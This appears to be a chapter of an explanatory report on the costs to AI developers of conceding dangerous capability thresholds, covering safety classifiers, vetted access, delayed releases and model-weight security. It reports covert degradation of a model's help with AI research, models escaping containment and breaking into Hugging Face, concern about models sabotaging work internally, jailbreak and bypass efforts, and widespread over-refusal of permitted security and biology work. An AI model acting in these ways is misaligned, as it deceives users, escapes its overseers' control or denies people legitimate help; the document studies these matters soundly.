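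The work also required more staff. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams. It did not say how many people that was. Skilled engineers are scarce, and those working on classifiers cannot improve the product at the same time. Classifiers also need staff after launch, because they must be retrained as people find ways past them. Anthropic later announced a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Paying outsiders to attack the system is cheap by comparison, as the bounty programme for the 2025 prototype paid out $95,000 in total.

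### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable's system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards, disclosed that the model would also give deliberately weaker help with building frontier AI systems, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a fierce reaction to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" and anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. People who believe that argument will discount a developer's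 next announcement that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

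The hidden limits may well have blocked fewer requests, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. But a customer who receives a poor answer needs to know whether the model failed or a safeguard limited its response. If a hidden safeguard might be responsible, every disappointing answer becomes suspect, including those no safeguard touched, and a false-positive rate doesn't measure that loss of trust.

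### Changes after launch

Anthropic withdrew Fable on 12 June because of a US export-control order and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. It added the classifier because Amazon researchers had reported a way around the model's safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that many less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that the technique had only got Fable to do ordinary defensive work. If that is right, the classifier interrupted programmers more often while adding very little safety.

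Over several weeks, the company reduced the classifier's false positives in biology by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and training a new version. On 7 August it reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85 per cent in its tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or a biology course should now usually get an answer from Fable.

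Professional researchers gained much less. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better classifiers can remove mistaken blocks, but not all of these blocks are mistakes. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and an attacker might ask for the same instructions. No classifier can tell the two people apart from the request alone, so Anthropic's answer is to give vetted researchers more access.

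The model loses usefulness in the areas where it has the most to offer. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design around ten times faster for its own protein designers. A biologist who gets an answer from a weaker model instead may lose much of the reason to pay for the new one.

### What outside testers received

Companies that compare models ran into the same blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in the AI newsletter The Batch while Fable was withdrawn, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. It also reports that the model refused about 35 per cent of Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long practical tasks.

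Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall score only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and its rank from second to ninety-fourth. As in the biologist example above, the average loss was negligible but the loss in one field was very large.

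They also show how much performance a fallback can preserve. With Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, Fable kept its second place in science, because the weaker model could handle most of them. Fallbacks helped less on Agents' Last Exam, where the tasks were harder. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable did without interruption and 17.6 per cent on those where Opus 4.8 took over. Those were different tasks, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the loss. But Fable trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by one point on the uninterrupted tasks and by two points on all tasks.

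Business customers using Fable through the developer interface had to switch on the fallback themselves, or a blocked request returned no answer. They also had to accept a new rule letting Anthropic keep all requests and answers for 30 days to investigate attacks and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified test on those terms. A hospital or law firm with confidential records might hesitate for the same reason.

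### Complaints from security teams

Classifiers are a particular problem for people who defend computer systems, because defenders use the same words and often the same tools as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Models systematically refused requests that contained sensitive security terms, even though the students had permission to do everything they were asking about.

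David Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, calls the delay caused by a model's refusal a "safety penalty". His example in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, but the change delayed its response. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to make that switch, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could have done it during an emergency.

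He argues that such refusals were once worth accepting in exchange for much better models, but that freely available models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. Attackers can choose a model that won't refuse them, while defenders who rely on commercial services have to wait. The example supports his advice to keep a second model ready. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards help attackers overall, because attackers who gave up after being refused are harder to see than delayed defenders.

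### Which refusals come from a concession

Developers train models to refuse plainly dangerous requests whether or not the models have crossed a capability threshold, and some developers are much worse than others at avoiding refusals of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* compares how models respond to biology research prompts. Among nine models that refused at least 95 per cent of the clearly dangerous prompts, refusals of harmless ones ranged from 3 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 91 per cent for Kimi K2.6. Because this range is so wide, a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a developer has conceded that its model crossed a threshold.

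Refusals count as a result of conceding the threshold only if the developer would not have imposed them after a below-threshold finding. Most of Fable's biology blocks meet that test. Anthropic already blocked a narrow group of requests about biological weapons on earlier models, and it widened the blocks because it judged that Fable could significantly help a malicious researcher, including a well-resourced one. The early false positives still count despite the large drop in August, because they came from the decision to release a dangerous model before its classifier was precise.

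Anthropic gives a safety reason for blocking the training of rival models: a copy of Fable's abilities might reach the public without safeguards. But any company with a valuable model would want to stop competitors from copying it, even if the model were harmless. The limits on AI research are harder to classify, because Anthropic's stated goal of not speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms serves both safety and its own commercial position.

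Many of the security teams' complaints may have little to do with concessions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* describes refusals by models whose ordinary safety training makes them react to alarming words, and Bianco doesn't identify the model that refused Hugging Face or say whether its developer had conceded a cybersecurity threshold. Attributing all such refusals to concessions would exaggerate how many a developer could avoid by finding that its model was below a threshold.

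Public rankings may also affect how much a developer suffers for being too cautious. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. Suppose, with invented weights, that refusing harmful requests counts for two-thirds of the score. A model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones would score 92.7, the same as a model that refuses 90 per cent and answers 98 per cent. Customers would find the first far more annoying, because it blocks ten times as many harmless requests.

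The index is a better guide to ordinary caution than to the usefulness lost when a developer concedes a threshold. It starts with harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves more nuanced cases for later versions. But the blocks that reduce Fable's usefulness most are on requests that are legitimate from one person and dangerous from another.

### Answering part of the request

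A developer can also train the model to give a limited answer instead of refusing. OpenAI introduced one such method, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new method rewards the model for helpfulness and penalises dangerous content in the answer, with heavier penalties for worse content. If asked about a pathogen, the model might explain how the disease spreads but leave out the laboratory steps.

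This works for students and worried patients, who seldom need the missing details, but less well for virologists, who often do. The model also has to be open about what it has left out. Otherwise the user is in much the same position as the AI researchers who received weakened answers from Fable.

Safe-completion training can reduce blunt refusals, but a developer that has conceded a threshold would find it hard to rely on training alone. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, a model with ordinary safety training blocked only 14 per cent of jailbreak attempts, and adding classifiers raised that to 95 per cent. Those tests came before safe-completion training, which might do better, but OpenAI still uses classifiers alongside it. A fast one picks out sensitive topics, and a second, which takes more compute, examines what the first has flagged.

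## Limited and delayed release

A developer that can't build a filter precise enough to separate vaccine researchers from attackers can limit who uses the model or delay its release. Both choices cost the company sales it could have made immediately if it had found the model to be below the threshold.

### Ways to hold a model back

The most drastic choice is to withhold the model from everyone, including the developer's staff. The developer then earns nothing from a model it has already paid to train and cannot learn how the model behaves in ordinary use.

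If the company lets its own programmers and researchers use the model, it still gives up the sales, but they work faster. The company may still have to pay for safeguards, since OpenAI's framework requires them for a Critical model even during development.

A developer can also offer the model only to a few vetted partners, who pay for it and report problems. The developer then gives up the mass market and has to choose and supervise the partners. It can instead sell a guarded version to the public and a less guarded one to approved customers, which keeps most of the market. In that case, it mainly loses the value of the requests its safeguards block, and it has to vet everyone who wants the less guarded version.

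### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which vetted partners would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Quartz (2026) reported that the company believed the model could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic did not plan to release this model generally, according to a statement quoted by the AI vendor WaveSpeedAI, but it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to all its users.

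Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These were spread across more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. About 50 organisations therefore had the model for eight weeks, and at most about 200 had it when a public version was released on 9 June.

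Anthropic set the partners' price for Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That was five times the price of its Opus models, since the models that followed in June cost $10 and $50, which The Decoder noted was double the Opus price. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations if they shared the credits equally, so the list price is a poor guide to what it earned. The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million, because it had to pay only for the computing.

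By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic had learned from them that people could not check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. But because the programme was for security teams, Anthropic could not learn from it how well the model would work for students or biologists, and had to deal with their complaints after the public launch.

Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, holding the model back could give defenders only about that much of a head start.

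### One model sold in two versions

In the same announcement on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, and that as far as it knew, no developer had yet built them. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had begun selling a public version of a model it had restricted to a handful of organisations.

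Part of the explanation is that Anthropic gave up on making its safeguards precise as well as strong. Outside attackers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. A sceptic could also conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger in April, or that it cut the wait short because waiting was expensive. The dates fit either explanation about as well as they fit Anthropic's.

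Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it to the Glasswing partners at the same price. The two versions released in November also share a price, $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic vets customers for the extra freedom but does not charge them more for it. OpenAI first offered its specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*), but it does charge more. The software directory TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* entry lists the price as $20 and $100, well above that of the general GPT-6 models.

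A developer gives up little by selling separate public and restricted versions of a model in fields where the safeguards seldom intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2, the public version, scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. In cybersecurity and protein design, most customers can't buy the model's full ability, but it still helps the developer advertise. Anthropic's product page for the public version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, includes Mythos 5.2's scores in both fields.

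A developer can also sell the results of a restricted model's work without giving customers direct access to the model. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their software with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product, and worked with security companies to build the model into their tools. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security.

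### OpenAI's approach to cybersecurity

OpenAI began with wider access. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred to check identities by clear, increasingly automated rules. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Even so, OpenAI limited its most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

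OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how approval changes the response to a request for working code that demonstrates a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, it writes the code but refuses to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do both. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so approval gave customers more permission than added capability.

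OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on several models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. For that model, OpenAI requires Daybreak Red, which only organisations can apply for. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval.

The two companies have partly changed places on individual access. Since October, Anthropic has let individuals with a paid subscription apply for its lowest tier of cybersecurity access, which now includes Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher can apply for fewer restrictions on Anthropic's strongest public-generation model but has no ordinary way to get them on OpenAI's. OpenAI's tighter rules apply to Astra, its first Critical model, and to GPT-6.1 and 6.2. This is consistent with a developer losing more of its market when it concedes a higher threshold, although OpenAI may have had other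 reasons for tightening its rules.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI accepts only organisations into its trusted-access programme for biology. The terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by employees, and a named person who oversees access. A customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms, and OpenAI can end that access without a refund.

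This programme covers OpenAI's general models. Organisations have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model. OpenAI pays for access for selected developers of biodefence tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Like Anthropic with its Glasswing credits, OpenAI is giving up revenue so that a restricted model can be used for public benefit.

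In June, Anthropic planned to let a small number of researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, and it now runs a verification programme for life scientists. Approval for cybersecurity work does not change the biology safeguards, so a company that works in both fields has to apply twice.

Requiring users to belong to an institution is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity. Dangerous biological work usually needs a laboratory, and a respectable laboratory has safety staff who can answer for its researchers, whereas many people who find software flaws work alone.

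### What applicants have to provide

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, sets out three tiers. The highest two cover authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Test attacks on ordinary systems | Test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
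| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government.

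An identity check can't stop a thief from taking over an honest customer's account, so Anthropic adds security rules. Even at the lowest tier, an organisation must replace its API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. OpenAI has similar requirements. Its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by an outside verification company, followed by a review by OpenAI, and requires Daybreak Red customers to use a central company login.

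The rules exclude some legitimate customers. People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply, and freelance testers can't get a higher level of access than Defense Access. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work, so a new firm may be unable to qualify even if its staff are skilled.

Companies that want to build the less guarded model into their own products face broader restrictions. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI limits ordinary Daybreak access to a customer's internal work and directs companies with outside customers to a separate partner programme. A developer that sells through other companies could lose more revenue from these rules than from turning away individuals.

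Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a security team investigating a break-in may be handling the records it least wants to share. Some existing customers may keep their exemptions from Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, but others must accept the rule or wait for a planned system that would store the data on infrastructure they control. OpenAI's approval does not include an exemption either.

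### What a month's delay costs

A simple invented example gives an idea of the money involved. Suppose that a new model would earn $500 million a month, and that its developer delays it by one month. Customers use an older model in the meantime, which preserves 60 per cent of that revenue. The loss is

monthly revenue × months of delay × (1 − share kept)

$500 million × 1 × (1 − 0.6) = $200 million

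This is also the cost of conceding in the earlier example, where a developer weighs a concession against the risk of exposure. A two-month delay would raise that cost to $400 million, and the developer would then gain nothing by conceding, even if it were certain that the model was past the threshold. Anthropic's public release came nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, so delays of about two months do happen.

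The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Loss from one month's delay |
|---|---|
| None | $200 million |
| Older model keeps 90% of the revenue | $50 million |
| Older model keeps 30% of the revenue | $350 million |
| Too little computing to sell more than $400 million of the new model | $100 million |
| Some customers buy early at a higher price | $167.5 million |
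| Some customers leave for a year | $320 million |

A developer short of computing capacity loses fewer sales to a delay than it appears to, because it could not have made all of those sales. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it as a standard part of them only when it had enough capacity.

A developer can recover some of the lost revenue by charging more for limited access. In the table, customers who would normally provide a tenth of sales get the model immediately at two and a half times the price, and buy half as much. They spend $62.5 million instead of the $30 million they would have spent on the older model. This reduces the loss by about a sixth, so high prices for a few partners don't come close to replacing the revenue from a public launch.

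Losing customers could matter more. If 2 per cent of the expected business went to a rival for a year, the developer would lose another $120 million. During the delay, the developer also goes without data from ordinary use, which Anthropic relies on to find new attacks and reduce mistaken blocks. However, employees can use the model while customers wait, and if it speeds up work on the next model, the company may recover part of the lost time.

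All these figures are for revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller. If computing cost 40 cents per dollar of sales on both models, the original $200 million in lost revenue would mean $120 million in lost profit.

### Pauses over containment

Developers also hold models back because they doubt they can contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It was the company's second pause in two months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had improved its security after one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, but that the improvements proved insufficient.

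OpenAI conceded on 1 September, less than three weeks before the pause, that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. But the pause followed a containment failure, which would have given OpenAI reason to stop even if it had found the model below every threshold, so not all of the expense was a cost of conceding. The capability and the containment failure are still related, because a model that is good at breaking into computer systems may also be good at getting out of one.

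A training pause can cost more than a late release because it may also delay later models. With the invented figures above, the developer would lose about $73 million from an eleven-day delay, and a similar amount on each later model until it caught up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the pause as carrying a competitive cost.

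In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping. A second Axios article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found such models hard to contain or control, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

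Keeping a model internal would preserve some of its value to its developer, but Anthropic responded that this does not make the model safe. Vetting customers protects the public from people who would misuse a model, but it could not have prevented OpenAI's September incident, in which a model still in research reached the internet.

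## Protecting the model weights

Vetting customers and filtering their requests works only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere, where the developer can't filter requests or close accounts. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Anthropic expects that most of a model's help with biological weapons would come through long, repeated exchanges, and a stolen copy would allow any number of them.

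Thieves who stole a model's weights would gain a valuable product. If the developer has a sound inability argument, they would gain no real help with a weapon, but if it has conceded a threshold, they might. By conceding, the developer also confirms to thieves that the weights are worth stealing, although a capable attacker could learn much the same from public test scores.

Running stolen weights costs very little. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a billion tokens would cost less than $5,000. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

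### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attackers that a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

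| Level | Attackers | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access; interfaces that make copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
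| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely separate network for weights outside production use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND treats insiders as a central problem at SL3, partly because a criminal who takes over an employee's account looks like that employee. At SL4, attackers may know of many unreported software flaws, so the developer can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. RAND warns that the developer may therefore have to change how its data centres are set up, and that it must sacrifice much more productivity and convenience at SL4 than at lower levels.

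The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some considered unnecessary or unworkable. A developer that concedes a threshold calling for SL4 therefore can't be sure what it will have to build.

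In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps doing some of SL4. The speaker added that no public statement confirms this. If the estimate is right, many developers have already begun the work they would have to do if conceding a threshold required SL3, but they have yet to start much of the work for SL4.

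### What Anthropic added in May 2025

Anthropic's baseline standard, ASL-2, already covered opportunistic theft. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement described the stricter ASL-3 as suitable for defending against sophisticated non-state attackers. To meet that standard, the company introduced more than 100 new controls.

It considered one of them, a limit on outgoing data, to be more unusual and experimental than the rest. The limit takes advantage of the size of the weights. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, whereas a stolen password or document can leave a network in an instant. Suppose that a model takes up 2 terabytes and an intruder can send out 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm. The theft would take

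2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 days

An intruder who could send out 1,000 gigabytes a day would need two days to steal the weights. Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that thieves would have great difficulty finishing before the company noticed them. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

RAND's experts argued fiercely about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Part of the difficulty is the volume of legitimate traffic. A hypothetical service that sends 500 million 4-kilobyte answers a day sends out 2 terabytes, as much as the whole model in the example. The developer therefore can't simply cap its total traffic and has to distinguish customers' answers from everything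 else.

Anthropic also requires employees who need access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires after a limited time. A thief who has taken over one employee's account would still need to deceive or recruit somebody else.

Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on employees' computers, which blocks simpler kinds of malicious software. It also tightened the review of changes to important code. Its cloud partners must apply equivalent protections, so they bear some of the expense.

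### The expense and the drag on research

No developer seems to have published the financial cost of reaching any of RAND's security levels. In the main chapters of its report, RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next but gives no dollar figures. The published estimates mostly concern staff and time.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard anticipated that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security. In May 2025 the share was 5.2 per cent, including related roles. A year earlier the company had put it at around 8 per cent. Conceding the threshold therefore doesn't seem to have required a larger share of staff to work on security, although the company was growing and may have counted differently each time.

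The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that the research and development for SL5 could take five years and massive investment. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, is more hopeful. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a developer switch to it within six months of deciding to. That depends on starting long beforehand, since nobody can quickly put up a shielded building or redesign a chip.

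A developer pays for much of this only once, when it designs the controls, buys equipment and hires auditors. But the controls slow researchers for as long as they are in place, because researchers must wait for a colleague's approval, submit code for extra review and get new programs cleared before running them. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes and reported that the new review rules did not significantly slow its engineers. It did not publish a measurement of the total time lost to the controls.

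Small delays could still cost more than the equipment. Suppose the controls cost $20 million to build and make research take 3 per cent longer. A year's work would then take eleven extra days. If each month of delay loses $200 million, as in the late-release example, the developer would lose about $73 million every year. If the controls made research take 20 per cent longer, the delay would be 73 days and the loss about $487 million. These figures assume that progress is limited by researchers' time, so a company that is mostly waiting for computing capacity would lose less.

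### The insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders". The latter term covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

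Anthropic gives its reason in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threshold concerned a danger that arises when many people can use an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought those employees did not significantly affect the risk. The other threshold that called for ASL-3 concerned automated AI research, where Anthropic worried mainly about a model sabotaging the company's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

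Critics replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so the critics doubted that a company could be well protected against such groups without also being protected against its own staff. They also found the timing suspicious, since Anthropic might have discovered that it needed ASL-3 security while it still fell short of the old standard, and then lowered the standard. They acknowledged that it could have relied on temporary measures in the meantime.

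Anthropic's reason is plausible for novices, who are much more likely to find a jailbreak online than to break into a company. It is weaker if a thief publishes the weights, because one theft could then give many people an unguarded model. Requiring a second person's approval answers part of the critics' worry about hijacked accounts. The timing shows how a developer can reduce the burden of a concession without changing its finding about the model, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its rules.

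Karnofsky recalled that employees had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed it should stop even skilled technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had the lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without its limits on outgoing data. If he is right, those limits, the company's most experimental control, went beyond what the narrowed standard required.

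### SL4, SL5 and the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's safety policy used to imply that the company had to keep out state-backed attackers once a model crossed the next capability thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and made this a recommendation for the whole industry, arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. Version 3.4, in force since July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. A model reaches one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, and the other if it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams.

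Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at the weapons threshold, and it promises to complete "moonshot" projects in security research at the research threshold. Conceding either threshold therefore no longer commits the company to SL4. It must still keep its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices, a commitment that Williams and Freund list among those that don't depend on what competitors do.

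When Anthropic announced the change, it cited RAND's conclusion that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. That is good evidence that no company could promise to keep out the most capable states, but it doesn't show that SL4, the level Anthropic now recommends to everyone, is out of reach. RAND reported in 2024 that confidential computing, which protects the weights while a computer is using them, was not yet ready for production, but it thought that using it correctly was feasible in the near term. Karnofsky's view that keeping out state-backed attackers would have meant something close to a pause gives Anthropic's decision stronger support.

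The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes in more detail what SL5 would require. It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The developer would keep its models on a network with no outside connection, in rooms built like those governments use for secret intelligence. The rooms would normally have no windows, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

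The weights themselves would sit in even more isolated "enclaves", each within a single building. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively, because every program would first have to pass testing and receive a digital signature. Large amounts of data could move between enclaves only on encrypted disks. Developers might therefore be unable to train one model across several sites, which they would otherwise do by sending data continuously between them. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training could continue if staff carried updates between sites once a day.

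The draft covers research, training and use within the company, but not ordinary service to customers over the internet. RAND also wrote that developers would need more research before they could serve a model to customers while meeting SL5. Until someone solves that problem, a developer that accepted SL5 as the consequence of a finding would in effect be agreeing to use the model only within the company.

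Some of the remaining problems are outside a developer's control. Current AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and chipmakers need years to add them. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect data planted to corrupt a model.

### What a developer would pay for anyway

Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic build up its security capacity more aggressively, which he thinks was good, and he considers the limits on outgoing data a fairly good bet. But he worries that concentrating on the weights led the company to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that would protect it against all sorts of attack. If he is right, staff did less ordinary security work because the company conceded the threshold.

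Much of the other spending would have made sense without a concession because, as RAND points out, developers have always had a commercial reason to protect their models. As with refusals, the cost of conceding includes only what the company could have avoided or postponed if it had found the model to be below the threshold. If a developer spends $100 million on security and would have spent $70 million anyway, conceding cost it $30 million.

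The concession probably explains little of the controls on employees' software, because they also protect customers' data and trade secrets. Anthropic had discussed two-person approval in July 2023, almost two years before it conceded anything, so that measure is hard to attribute entirely to the concession. The limits on outgoing data are the clearest example of a measure that can be attributed to it. Karnofsky says that the policy certainly led to more work on them, and they do little to protect secrets that take up less space than a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away some of a developer's research ideas.

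Even those limits have some commercial value, since a rival with stolen weights would avoid the cost of training. A developer can switch off a classifier if later tests show that the model is below the threshold, but it would have less reason to remove defences that also protect its business.

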